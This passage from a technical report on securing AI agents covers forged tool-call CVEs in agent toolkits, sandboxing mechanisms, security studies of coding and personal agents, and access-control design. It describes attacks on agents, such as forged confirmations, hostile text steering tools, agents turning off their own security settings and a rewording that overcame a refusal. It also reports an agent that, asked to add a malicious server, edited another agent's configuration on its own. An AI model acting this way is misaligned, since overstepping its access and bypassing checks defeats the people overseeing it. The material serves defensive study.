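The first product was Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents. It includes a managed harness, a wrapper that AWS operates for its customers. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a logged-in caller could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the harness could run the tool without calling the model. The harness didn't check whether the model had produced the call. The Hacker News lists a severity of 8.6.

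Since 31 July, the service has rejected any tool call that a caller places in the last message. Customers don't have to do anything. Callers can still return the results of tools that run in their own program, because the agent needs those results to continue. AWS's *Security and access controls* explains that for these tools, the harness stores the model's call in the session and accepts only a matching result from the same session.

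In Google's ADK, the toolkit whose web interface needed so many repairs, the flaw concerned approvals. Developers can mark a tool as requiring confirmation, so that ADK holds each call until a person agrees. Google added this step in September 2025, according to the release notes in *github google/adk-python v1.14.0* (2025). An attacker who could insert or alter events in a session's history could forge the confirmation. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) lists three missing checks:

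- ADK didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent that was running.
- It didn't check that the tool required confirmation in the first place.
- It didn't compare the arguments, the values for the tool to use, with those in the original call.

A forged confirmation could therefore run a tool even though nobody had requested confirmation for it. Google added the checks in version 2.5.0, released on 16 July 2026. The severity score of 9.3 applies to an attacker on the network with no account, which fits an application that lets strangers write to a session's history. If only the application can write to that history, the attacker first needs another way to gain access.

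The same release fixed a related flaw that has no CVE number. In resumable mode, ADK accepted user messages that contained tool calls and could run those calls without involving the model. Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that Google assigned a CVE number only to the forged-confirmation flaw because resumable mode is newer and off by default. A team that tracks only CVE numbers could miss this one, although upgrading to 2.5.0 fixes both.

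The third company, Vercel, makes tools for web developers. Two of its packages connect its AI toolkit to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The agent runs in a sandbox, but some of its tools run outside it, on the host machine, where they may look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. A relay passes the agent's calls from the sandbox to those tools.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) explains that the relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Like SmythOS's debugging headers, this was weak evidence of where a request came from, because whoever starts a process can influence its command line. Untrusted code in the sandbox could therefore use the host's tools without the model calling them.

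NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* covers the same flaw in the Codex package, though it mistakenly names the OpenCode package. Both flaws have a severity of 6.3. Exploiting them required Linux, an active session with at least one host tool, and hostile code already in the sandbox. Coding agents often install packages and run build scripts written by strangers, which makes the last condition easier to meet.

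Vercel removed the check on the command line. The relay now accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, one-time authorization for the tool and input that the model requested.

| Flaw | Severity | What the software failed to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore harness (CVE-2026-18830) | 8.6 | Whether the model wrote the tool call | AWS's servers reject tool calls in the last message |
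| Google ADK (CVE-2026-18236) | 9.3 | Whether a confirmation matched a real, pending call | Version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel's Codex package (CVE-2026-64650) | 6.3 | Whether the model had requested the call | Version 1.0.29 |
| Vercel's OpenCode package (CVE-2026-64651) | 6.3 | Whether the model had requested the call | Version 1.0.28 |

When Ingber and Ivgi gave their talk, the vendors' advisories and the CVE records contained no information on whether attackers had used any of these flaws. The researchers said they had sent working demonstrations to the vendors but not published them.

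### Why safeguards on the model have no effect

In the AgentCore flaw, as in the debug feature that IBM's testers found, the request reached the tool without passing through the model. Several common safeguards don't apply to such requests.

A forged tool call already has the form of a finished model output, so defenses that influence what the model writes cannot prevent it. These defenses include prompt instructions and refusal training, which makes a model less likely to write harmful outputs. A more careful or more capable model would not help either, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would find none behind the forged call.

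Content filters usually check the text that enters or leaves the model, so they also miss forged calls that bypass it. A filter on every incoming request could still check a forged call but might not flag it, because a request such as "Change the year in record 5120" contains no harmful language even when it is forged.

Checks at the tool still apply to forged calls, just as they do to calls from the model. For example, AWS says that customers who serve tools through its gateway, a separate checkpoint for requests, can write policies that examine each call's caller, conditions and arguments.

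The ADK and Vercel flaws differ slightly because the model may have been running normally. Even if it had refused a similar request earlier in the session, that refusal would not have stopped a forged confirmation or a call from a malicious package.

### The shortcut that AWS left in Strands

AWS fixed its managed service but left a similar shortcut in Strands Agents, its open-source toolkit for building agents. AWS built the service, a managed agent harness, on Strands, according to Digital Today's *AWS adds managed agent harness to AgentCore to simplify AI agent deployment*.

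The Hacker News examined the current Python code on 5 August and found that it still skipped the model when the latest message contained a tool call. In April, somebody had proposed removing this shortcut, warning that outsiders could use it to run tools, but the project closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it. The reports that AWS had left the code unchanged were therefore correct at the time of the talk.

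Skipping the model in this situation was also intentional, and the Strands Agents release notes list it as a new feature. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now documents it as a security matter and warns that whoever writes the tool call chooses both the tool and its arguments.

Ingber and Ivgi said AWS told them the behaviour falls on the customer's side of its shared responsibility model, which divides security work between AWS and its customers. They said AWS also told them it would change the documentation instead of the code. The Hacker News reported that AWS has not published a CVE number for Strands itself.

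There is a good argument for AWS's position. A toolkit runs inside the customer's own program, which could call any of the tools directly, so a check in the toolkit can't restrict that program. The toolkit also can't distinguish messages the program wrote from messages the program copied from a stranger's request. In the managed service, AWS receives the requests itself and can reject a forged call before it reaches the agent.

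This explains why the customer has to protect the message history, but it is a weaker reason to keep the shortcut on by default. A developer may reasonably have a browser send back the whole conversation with each new question, without realizing that the last message can act as a command. Strands already has a narrower mechanism for restoring a tool call that the agent stored before an interruption. Agents could still resume after a pause if only stored calls ran by default. Some programs that deliberately supply their own calls would stop working, but their developers could turn the old behaviour back on.

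Outsiders have no way to insert a tool call into a Strands application that accepts only plain text from its users and keeps the history in storage that only the application can write to. The Strands documentation recommends this arrangement.

For applications that must accept messages from outside, it advises removing tool calls from the end of the history until the last message contains none. Removing only one message may not be enough, because the message before it could also contain a tool call. Even then, a forged tool result earlier in the history could mislead the model about what had happened and affect what it does next.

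Customers can also run Strands or another toolkit on AgentCore without the managed harness. AWS warns that its servers don't reject forged calls in this setup, so customers have to check the input themselves.

### Recording calls and binding approvals

The repairs by AWS, Google and Vercel suggest that any server should run a tool call on the model's authority only if the server recorded the model making that call. They also suggest that each approval should be valid for only one tool, one set of arguments and one session.

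To apply the rule, the server stores a record (*s*, *i*, *t*, *a*) whenever the model writes a tool call. Here *s* is the session, *i* is a new identifier for the call, *t* is the tool and *a* is the set of arguments. An approval counts only if it matches all four parts of a pending record.

Suppose the library again lets staff edit records through the assistant, as long as a librarian approves each edit. A librarian notices that a large-print *Middlemarch* has the publication year 2091 and asks the assistant to change it to 2019.

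1. The model writes a call to the edit tool with the record number, 5120, and the new year.
2. The server stores the call with its session and a new identifier, then shows the librarian the record, the old year and the new one.
3. The librarian approves, and the browser sends the approval to the server with the call's identifier.
4. The server finds the pending call, checks that the approval belongs to the same session and matches the tool and arguments, and confirms that the librarian may still edit records.
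5. The server marks the call as used and runs its own stored copy.

Running the stored copy prevents anyone from altering the arguments between the approval and the edit. Checking the librarian's permission again follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check.

| Request that reaches the server | What the server does |
|---|---|
| An edit call that the model never wrote | Refuses it, because there is no record of the call |
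| An approval for record 5120 that somebody has changed to record 5121 | Refuses it, because the arguments differ |
| The approval for 5120 sent a second time | Refuses it, because the call is no longer pending |
| The same approval sent from a reader's session | Refuses it, because the session differs |
| An approval clicked by an agent that controls the librarian's browser | Accepts it |
| An edit that the model proposed because of hostile text in a catalogue record, and that the librarian approved | Accepts it |

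The last two rows show limits of the rule. A matching approval is evidence that somebody used the librarian's session to agree to this exact edit, but the server can't verify that it was the librarian. Hostile text can also cause the model to write a harmful call, which the server will record as genuine. In that case, protection depends on the librarian noticing the problem or on another check that forbids the edit no matter who asked for it.

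Google's fix to ADK checks a confirmation against the original tool call in the session's history. ADK now rejects tool calls in users' messages, so an attacker who can only send such messages can't forge the original call that way. But someone who could write directly to the stored history could presumably forge both the call and its confirmation, so only the server should be able to write to it.

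Some servers store nothing between requests, which makes them easier to run in large numbers. They can send the pending call to the user's browser with an HMAC, a short code computed from the call and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code for an altered call. Version 7 of Vercel's AI toolkit offers signed approvals of this kind as an option, and it also checks a tool's inputs again before the agent resumes. The Hacker News links these controls to a June fix for forged approvals, with credit to Anthropic's model Claude and Anthropic's security team.

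The signature has to cover *s*, *i*, *t* and *a* together to enforce the whole rule. If it covered only the tool's name, an approval for one edit would work for any other edit. A signed approval also remains valid if somebody sends it again, so the server needs at least a short list of the identifiers it has already used.

An approval step can also fail when the call did come from the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes a tool for running operating-system commands in a companion package to Strands. The tool asked a person to approve each command, but the model could turn off that request through one of the values it supplied. Hostile text that the agent read could therefore lead the model to skip the approval. Later in August, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) disclosed another way to bypass approval, in the same package's tool for running Python. The server should use settings that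 the model can't change to decide whether a call needs approval.

The rule makes products somewhat harder to build and use. Users have to approve a call again if it expires or if they want to change a single value, and frequent requests may lead them to approve calls without reading them. Developers also have good reasons to run tools without a model, for instance in automated tests. They can do so through a separate interface with its own permission, such as the one AWS offers for running commands. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* recommends this interface for predictable jobs such as tests and builds, and advises customers to restrict who may use it.

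### Whether an authorized user gains anything

AWS points out in its bulletin that the AgentCore flaw exposed only the tools configured on a given harness. That doesn't necessarily make the flaw minor. It would be minor if being allowed to ask an agent to edit a record were the same as having access to the edit tool, because bypassing the model would then only save time.

This is right when the user could do everything the agent's tools can do, with any arguments. A librarian who is allowed to edit the whole catalogue in the staff program gains no new power by forging an edit call, and loses only some protection against mistakes. AWS recommends a similar arrangement, in which an agent's own account has no more privileges than the people and programs that can invoke it.

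Many agents have more authority than some of their users. For example, a library reader might be allowed to renew only their own loans, while the assistant's renewal tool can renew anyone's. If the only safeguard is a prompt telling the model to check whose loan it is, a forged call bypasses that check and the agent becomes a confused deputy. In the earlier notation of permitted pairs, bypassing the model is harmless only if (user, resource) is in *R* for every resource the agent's tools can reach.

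The service behind the tool may be unable to catch the mistake. When callers log in to the managed harness through AWS's account system, the harness doesn't pass the individual user's identity to the tools. Customers who need separate permissions for each user have to set up OAuth login.

A rule in the prompt was never a security boundary, so a user who forges a tool call to get around it hasn't bypassed one. AWS states that the harness doesn't enforce limits on an agent's behaviour. But without forging the call, the user would have to persuade the model, which may refuse. A forged call doesn't depend on the model's choice, so it would succeed every time unless another check stopped it.

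The authenticated caller may also be a company's website rather than a person. The website can forward customers' messages to the harness under its own account. AWS then sees an authorized caller, even though the tool call may come from a customer who has no AWS account. AWS advises such companies to check and clean the messages before forwarding them.

Approvals are another exception. An employee may be allowed to request a refund but not to approve it, and a forged approval would bypass the second person who has to approve it. The objection doesn't apply to Vercel's packages, because a malicious package in the sandbox was never allowed to use the host's tools.

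The limit to configured tools is reassuring for a harness that can only search a catalogue, but much less so for one with a shell tool, which is a good reason to give agents few tools. AWS notes that any code running in a session's virtual machine can obtain the credentials of the agent's account, so a caller who could run commands there might be able to do anything that account allows.

AWS also requires a separate permission to run commands directly in a session, on the grounds that not everyone who may invoke an agent should be able to do so. Before the fix, a caller without that permission could have done much the same thing by sending a forged call to the shell tool.

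## What sandboxing confines and what it leaves open

The damage from a forged call to a shell tool depends on where the tool runs. A command run under the user's own account can read and change almost everything the user can. A well-built sandbox may contain no passwords, have no network access and allow writing to only one folder.

Several mechanisms go by the name of sandboxing, and products usually combine them.

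| Mechanism | How it confines a program | Main gap when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Linux namespaces | Give the program its own version of something the whole machine shares, such as the network or the list of processes | The program still uses the host's kernel |
| seccomp (Linux) | Filters the system calls that the program may make | The filter can't tell one file from another |
| Landlock (Linux) | Lets a program give up access to files, ports and some other resources | Network rules name ports, not addresses |
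| Seatbelt (macOS) | Applies a written policy to a program and any programs it starts | The program still uses the host's kernel |
| Container | Combines namespaces with other limits around a packaged program | A flaw in the shared kernel can let the program out |
| WebAssembly runtime | Runs code that can affect the outside only through functions the host supplies | Covers only code compiled for it |
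| Virtual machine | Gives the program a separate kernel and simulated hardware | Flaws in the software that runs the virtual machine, and anything the operator shares with it |

### Files, network, processes and credentials

Landlock lets a Linux program restrict its own access to files without an administrator's help. As Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, the program lists the kinds of access to block, such as writing, and then the folders where they should still be allowed. It can't remove the rules afterwards, and every program it starts inherits them. A wrapper can therefore apply Landlock just before it runs an agent's command. But Landlock blocks only the kinds of access on the list. If the list includes writing but not reading, the command can still read every file the user's account can.

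Seatbelt does similar work on a Mac. Chromium uses it to confine parts of the browser, with policies that deny access to any file or system service they don't explicitly allow. Writing such a policy takes some experimentation because, according to the Chromium engineers kerrnel and rsesek, Apple had published no official documentation for the policy language as of 2020.

For confining network access, a namespace is the most useful of these mechanisms against flaws in local interfaces. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a network namespace isolates resources including network devices and ports. A program inside one has its own loopback, so connecting to localhost doesn't reach the user's localhost, where an agent's control interface may be listening. The operator can undo this isolation by sharing the host's network with the sandbox.

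Landlock's network rules are coarser because they can allow or deny a port number but can't specify the machine at the other end. A rule that allows port 443, which encrypted websites use, allows connections to all of those websites and to any program on the user's own computer that listens on that port. Products that need to allow only some sites therefore usually send traffic through a proxy that checks each destination.

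Local sockets, which some control interfaces use instead of a port, need their own rule. Landlock could not restrict connections to them until version 9 of its interface.

Limits on processes stop a program from interfering with other programs. A program in a separate process namespace can't see the programs outside it. Landlock can also stop it from sending them signals, which are short messages that can make a program quit. By default, Landlock also prevents it from using debugging functions on programs with more access than it has.

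Seccomp limits which system calls a program can make, and so how much of the kernel it can attack. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for sandbox developers. A seccomp filter can read only the values passed directly in a call, so it can't check a file's name, which is stored elsewhere in memory. However, seccomp can pause a call and pass it to an ordinary program for a decision.

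None of these mechanisms treats passwords and keys specially. A credential is out of reach only if the program can't read any file, setting or part of memory that holds a copy. Containers often fail to protect a key because somebody deliberately passes it in for the program to use. If a program needs to use a key it can't be trusted with, something outside the sandbox has to add the key to each approved request.

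The same product may offer less protection on an older computer. Salaün recommends that programs check which restrictions the kernel supports and drop the others, so that they still run with whatever protection is available. This is sensible for most software, but if somebody felt safe running an agent because of its network limits, it would be better for the agent not to start if the kernel can't enforce those limits.

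### Where the policy has to sit

A sandbox enforces a policy that somebody must be able to set. The sandboxed program must not be able to reach or change the component that sets the policy, or any route to it. Otherwise, the program can loosen the policy and then do what the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

In one example setup, a coding agent's sandbox lets commands write only to the user's project folder but doesn't restrict reading or network access. The wrapper runs outside the sandbox and keeps the policy in a settings file in another folder. It also serves a control page on a loopback port, where the user can change the policy after entering a token.

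| Possible route to a wider policy | Does the limit on writing close it? |
|---|---|
| The command edits the settings file | Yes |
| The command reads the token from a file and uses the control page | No, because it only reads a file and sends a request |
| The command asks an MCP server outside the sandbox to edit the settings file | No, because another program does the writing |
| The command changes a script in the project, which the user later runs outside the sandbox | No, because the command may write there |

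The write limit stops one program from changing the settings file, but the policy can still be changed by three other routes. Once the command has changed the policy, it can write anywhere, so the write limit no longer works. In DeepSeek Harness, the second route took even fewer steps because software in the sandbox could reach the control interface without a token.

Fixing this takes several changes. A separate network namespace would cut the command off from the control page, and limiting what the command can read would hide the token. The MCP server would have to refuse every request to change the wrapper's settings. The script is the hardest to deal with, because users want a coding agent to edit scripts. The user could run the project's scripts in a sandbox too, or read the changes first.

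Total isolation would make most agents useless, and the principle doesn't require it. A sandboxed agent usually has some channel to the outside, like the relay in Vercel's packages. The program at the other end must treat every message as coming from an untrusted caller and never accept a policy change through that channel.

### What a sandbox changed for coding agents

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) tested whether a company could give all its developers the same protections by building them into the wrapper. The study compared Claude Code, Codex, a small open-source wrapper called Pi, and SHarD, which is Pi with security controls added. Gore tested Claude Code and Codex both with and without similar controls. All the agents could act without asking permission, as they might for a developer who finds the prompts annoying.

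The controls included a rule against deleting files and a sandbox called nono, which uses Seatbelt on the Mac in the study. They also included a scanner for skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that extend an agent. Of the 23 tests, nine covered hostile or sensitive content, six covered skills, six covered the sandbox, and two covered permitted and forbidden tools. A pass scored 1, a mixed result 0.5 and a failure 0.

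| Agent | Sandbox tests, before | Sandbox tests, after | All tests, before | All tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.3% | 100% | 60.9% | 87.0% |
| Codex | 50.0% | 83.3% | 45.7% | 69.6% |
| Pi, then SHarD | 66.7% | 100% | 52.3% | 78.3% |

There were only six sandbox tests, so these gains amount to two and a half tests for Claude Code and two for each of the others. Two of the six check that the agent can still take permitted actions, such as opening an approved website, and an agent with no sandbox should pass those too. The other four cover a forbidden website, a forbidden folder and two attempts to change a system setting.

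Gore also gives SHarD an adjusted score of 100%, which excludes the nine content tests. The study had dropped the filter meant for those tests because the filter wrongly flagged the skill scanner as an attack and stopped it from working. Codex fell short in the sandbox tests because nono's network filter conflicted with Codex's own proxy, so Gore had to leave the filter off. Security products that work on their own can evidently disable one another, so they also need to be tested together.

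SHarD's rule against deletion searches the text of each shell command for two commands, and Gore acknowledges that a determined agent could get the same effect as those commands without using the shell tool. The sandbox's rules apply whichever tool the agent uses.

While testing Pi without controls, Gore asked it to add a malicious MCP server. Pi has no built-in way to do this, but instead of saying so, the agent searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and added the server to Claude Code's configuration. Nothing had attacked Claude Code, and the change did not go through its own checks. Each agent's settings therefore need protection from every other agent on the computer. Gore notes that a sandbox can provide this protection by keeping an agent to its own folders.

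Gore designed the tests to check whether each control works at all, not how well it would withstand someone trying to defeat it. None of the six sandbox tests had the agent try to reach a control interface on the same machine, so a product could score 100% and still have the weakness that undermined DeepSeek Harness.

### Four personal agents under attack

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues at TU Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy made a more demanding comparison of four open-source personal agents with different designs. OpenClaw has the most features, and IronClaw is a rewrite of OpenClaw aimed mainly at security. Nanobot keeps its core under 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it. NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

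Pirch and colleagues consider an attacker who can send messages to the agent or has written a skill, file or website that the agent uses. The attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings but has no direct access to the computer. They assume that the attacker can get the model to write anything and that the agent correctly pairs with its users. They exclude attacks on the web management interface because research on website security already covers them.

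They first checked each agent for nine kinds of protection that operating systems use. No agent kept one tool's data separate from another's, since all the tools share the model's input. Most kept logs that a malicious skill could overwrite. IronClaw had four broad permissions for its sandboxed tools, but detailed permissions were rare. The agents differed most in their sandboxes and network filters.

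Pirch and colleagues then tried 16 attacks on each agent. They ran every agent in a virtual machine, which they restored to the same state before each test, and used a monitor in the Linux kernel to record what the agent did. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts. Some attacks didn't apply to agents that lacked the necessary feature.

| | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
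|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off by default | WebAssembly, for tools that don't come through MCP | Linux only; off by default but turned on for the tests | Container around the whole agent |
| Network filter | None | List of permitted addresses for tools | None | Covers the whole agent |
| Successful attacks, out of those that applied | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |
| Successful attacks on the sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

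The last row is good evidence for sandboxing. Its five attacks tried to change the agent's code or configuration, or to read its standing instructions, environment variables or stored credentials. All five worked on OpenClaw, which had no sandbox turned on, and only two worked across the other three agents combined. IronClaw's one failure was serious, though, because an attacker could get the agent to change its own configuration and turn off security measures that were supposed to restrict it. NemoClaw prevented this by building the configuration into the container's image, where the agent can't change it.

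NemoClaw's total looks surprisingly poor for an agent that runs entirely inside a sandbox. This is because its container protects the computer from the agent. Skills, memory, logs and different users' conversations are all inside the container together, so it has no effect on an attack that starts and ends there. All four agents let one user obtain another's private data, and all four could be made to send messages to strangers through the messaging account they need for ordinary work.

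Pirch and colleagues single out IronClaw for being open to only seven attacks. Nanobot was also open to seven, out of a larger number that applied to it. The totals also count reading a list of contacts the same as rewriting the agent's code, which makes them a poor basis for choosing a product.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-122b-a10b, an open-weight model. Repeating them with GPT-5.5 made little difference on IronClaw, where six attacks still succeeded. On OpenClaw, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five, and all five sandbox attacks failed. A better model can evidently prevent a lot of harm in an agent without a sandbox. But the researchers didn't adapt their requests when testing OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, and on IronClaw a simple rewording overcame a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

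The comparison excludes web management interfaces, so it doesn't cover the leaked token or the guessed password in OpenClaw's gateway. An agent could resist all 16 attacks and still let any website its user visits take control of it.

### OpenShell and its supervisor

NemoClaw gets its sandbox from OpenShell, a runtime for agents from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* explains that OpenShell enforces the boundary while the operator keeps control from the host. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe the parts of its current design:

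- The gateway is the control interface, where people create agents, set policies and supply credentials.
- A supervisor for each agent decides whether to allow its outgoing requests.
- The sandbox contains the agent and its tools.
- The broker is a small program inside the sandbox that starts the agent, limits its files with Landlock and intercepts its network calls with seccomp.

When the agent opens a connection, for example to a company's project tracker, the request goes through these steps:

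1. The broker intercepts the call and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of request with the policy.
3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor replaces a dummy credential, the only one the agent has, with the real one.
4. The supervisor opens the connection itself and passes data back and forth.

An agent that took over the broker could stop it from forwarding the agent's calls, but wouldn't gain a network connection, because a further barrier around the sandbox blocks every network path except the one to the supervisor. The agent also never has the real key, so it can't leak it, although Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a carelessly written service might include the key in its reply.

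NVIDIA adds that the supervisor can allow a program to read data through a service's interface while blocking it from writing data through the same interface. OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a proposed policy stays within limits set by the operator. If it doesn't, the prover gives an example of an action that would exceed them. This helps people catch policies that allow more than they intended, which no barrier can do, but the prover can only check permissions that somebody has modelled.

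NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside each sandbox rather than outside it, and started the agent as a restricted child process. The supervisor fixed the file and process limits before the agent started, and the operator had to recreate the sandbox to change them. The operator could still change network rules and credentials while the agent ran. But an agent that escaped its process restrictions would have been in the same environment as the supervisor, which enforced its network policy and handled its credentials.

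Moving the supervisor to a separate container removes that weakness but leaves a smaller one. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so an agent that exploited a kernel flaw could reach the supervisor and perhaps the gateway.

### Airlock's second virtual machine

Airlock is a response to incidents in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines. Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, put the agent and its supervisor in two confidential virtual machines. The processor keeps these machines apart, and even the host's operating system can't read their memory. The prototype uses Arm's version of this technology.

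The agent's machine contains OpenShell's sandbox, including the broker. A second machine, called the Airlock machine, contains the supervisor and the gateway. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. Instead, it has two simulated devices, one for network-style connections and one for files. The Airlock machine operates both devices and checks every request against the user's policy, including requests from the agent's kernel.

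This design is unusually good at meeting the requirement about where the policy is kept. The supervisor connects to the broker but accepts no connections from the agent's machine, so the agent has no port to send a new policy to. The file checker accepts its policy only from inside the Airlock machine. Trusted firmware, the low-level software beneath both machines, prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else. A remote party can also request attestation, which is signed evidence of the software each machine started with and of the link between them.

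Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the agent, the whole operating system in its virtual machine, and the host computer's operating system as well. Even then, they claim four guarantees:

- The user's policy still applies to every file and network request that goes through the two devices.
- The agent can't read the credentials in the Airlock machine, which uses them only for approved requests.
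- The host can't read or alter the traffic between the two machines.
- The agent can't alter or prevent the audit log.

The last guarantee still partly holds if someone breaks into the Airlock machine. The machine sends its records to an outside ledger that only accepts new entries, so an intruder can't change records already sent. The ledger could still miss the last few seconds of records about files and some network traffic. It won't miss records of new encrypted web connections, because each connection waits until the ledger has confirmed its record.

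The other guarantees depend on the hardware, the firmware and all the software in the Airlock machine working correctly. That software is a lot to trust, because it includes a Linux kernel and has to process requests written by a hostile agent, but it is still a narrower target than a whole host operating system. The design reduces hidden channels, such as signals sent through the timing of requests, but may not eliminate them. It doesn't cover physical attacks or attempts to make the system unavailable.

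Abdollahi and colleagues also assume, more importantly for control interfaces, that policies and credentials arrive through an authenticated path and that the user has chosen the right policy. The gateway is still a control interface, even behind this hardware. If it accepted callers without a login, one of them could install a more permissive policy, and Airlock would enforce it.

The measured overhead is modest for typical work. No commercial processor with Arm's feature was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a small development board that imitates the feature in software. They ran 12 tasks six times each with OpenClaw and GPT-6.1 Sol, first in one virtual machine with ordinary OpenShell and then with Airlock.

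| Average per task | OpenShell in one virtual machine | Airlock | Airlock with the outside ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
| Increase over OpenShell | – | 7% | 11% |

Waiting for the model took up over 70% of the total time with or without Airlock, so the total obscures much of the slowdown. Time spent on local work rose by a third with Airlock, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger, and a typical task opened 14 or 15 such connections.

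Other kinds of work would slow down more. Large transfers between the two machines ran 51% to 70% slower than over a connection within one machine. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but throughput fell by 35% when a program saved each small change to disk before continuing, as databases often do. Real hardware may be faster, since the board handles some signals from its devices indirectly. Airlock is still a prototype, and adapting it to Intel's and AMD's processors would require those companies' cooperation.

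Even a perfect sandbox would not prevent the misuse of services that the agent has permission to use, which Abdollahi and colleagues list among their exclusions. If the library ran its assistant in Airlock and allowed it to edit the catalogue, the supervisor couldn't determine whether the reader who requested an edit was entitled to make it, so the catalogue would have to check.

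## Access control that holds for every client

The catalogue can make that check for every client because every edit reaches it, while a check in the wrapper covers only the requests that pass through the wrapper. A device or an online service can also enforce its own permissions, which still apply if the wrapper has a flaw.

### What each enforcement point knows

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six places to put an authorization check, from a guard beside the model to the service that holds the data. A check closer to the data is harder to bypass but has less information about the task.

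In the review's example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A guard beside the model could block that email, but not if a helper agent reaches the email tool by another route. The email service receives the call either way, but it can check only that the credential is valid and the recipient is outside. Without more information, it must either refuse all outside mail or send this message. Distinguishing this message from legitimate outside mail requires a component that has tracked where the instruction came from.

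The service limits what any caller can do, and the wrapper uses information about the task to refuse some of the actions the service allows.

An organization's database may already have suitable access rules. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, recommends that existing rules on rows, columns and documents also apply to the queries an agent writes. The alternative is to trust the model to respect people's permissions. The survey cites tests in which even strong models did this poorly when permissions conflicted or depended on someone's role.

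### A gateway in front of scientific instruments

Du and colleagues apply the same idea to physical equipment. They work mainly at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory, where agents help focus instruments, run scans and analyse data. The facility's control system, EPICS, represents each quantity a program can read or set, such as a motor's position, as a named process variable.

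Their September 2026 design recommends a dedicated gateway between the computer that runs the agent and the control system:

1. Administrators choose which process variables the gateway exposes to agents.
2. The gateway lets programs read those variables and refuses to change them.
3. If a workflow has to change something, administrators allow writing to only the variables it needs.

Du and colleagues give three reasons for putting the restriction at the gateway. It applies there to every wrapper, tool server and script on the agent's side. Nobody can remove it by changing the agent's code, and a skill that opens its own connection is still subject to it. The gateway can also log the agents' traffic and limit its rate separately from that of ordinary programs. Du and colleagues consider the gateway the most robust place to separate reading from writing, with checks in the tools as a second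 layer.

The gateway is a recommendation, and Du and colleagues don't report having built one. It would work only if the agent's computer had no other connection to the instruments. The program administrators use to change the gateway's list would also be a control interface, so it would need a login that agents can't use.

A program with permission to move a motor can still move it unsafely. Du and colleagues want the equipment's firmware or control layer to limit travel and speed where possible. They also want a shared lock so that two programs with permission can't command the same instrument at once.

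BAIT MCP, a tool server written for the facility's instruments, partly implements such a lock. It sends requests through a queue server that carries out one operation at a time, so an agent can't move a motor during a scan. But the queue server can't detect when an operator moves the motor by hand or a program contacts EPICS directly. BAIT MCP also leaves human approval to the wrapper, so equipment will move without review if the wrapper has no approval step.

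A read-only default can get in the way of useful work. An agent on the facility's accelerator investigated an unwanted 60 Hz motion of the beam by setting up and firing a trigger to capture measurements too fast to archive continuously. A read-only agent presumably couldn't have done this. The accelerator is also hard to divide into separate areas of permission, because it has a single control system with a few million channels. Most of the work done by Osprey, the agent platform used there, only requires reading. Osprey checks each write against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each one.

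### Roles, attributes and capabilities

An enforcement point also needs a rule to apply. Suppose the library wants readers to renew loans through the assistant, but only their own loans, and only if nobody else has reserved the book. Three common models of access control would lead to different rules:

| Model | Rule for the library assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | A caller with the role "reader" may renew loans | Doesn't distinguish one reader's loans from another's |
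| Attribute-based | A caller may renew a loan if its borrower is the reader who logged in and nobody has reserved the book | Depends on accurate facts about the reader, the loan and the book |
| Capability-based | The holder of this token may renew loan 7316 during the next ten minutes | Somebody has to issue the right token at the right time |

Roles are the easiest to administer and work well for broad divisions, such as readers and staff. They are too broad for renewals. Eykholt and colleagues consider role-based control insufficient for agents in general because untrusted text can influence how an agent uses a role's permissions. They recommend rules that also depend on attributes such as the user's identity and the data's owner and sensitivity.

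The attribute-based rule expresses the library's policy exactly, provided the lending service gets its facts from reliable sources. The service should take the reader's identity from the login, and the borrower and any reservation from its own records. If the model supplied the reader's identity in the tool call, a hostile message could make the model supply someone else's.

The third model uses the kind of token that Hardy preferred after the Tymshare incident. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as

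*c* = (*t*, *params*, *scope*, *ttl*, *σ*),

where *t* is a tool, *params* restricts the values the tool will accept, *scope* is reading, writing or executing, *ttl* is how long the token lasts, and *σ* is the issuer's signature. In the library, *t* would be the renewal tool, *params* would allow only loan 7316, *scope* would be writing, and *ttl* would be ten minutes.

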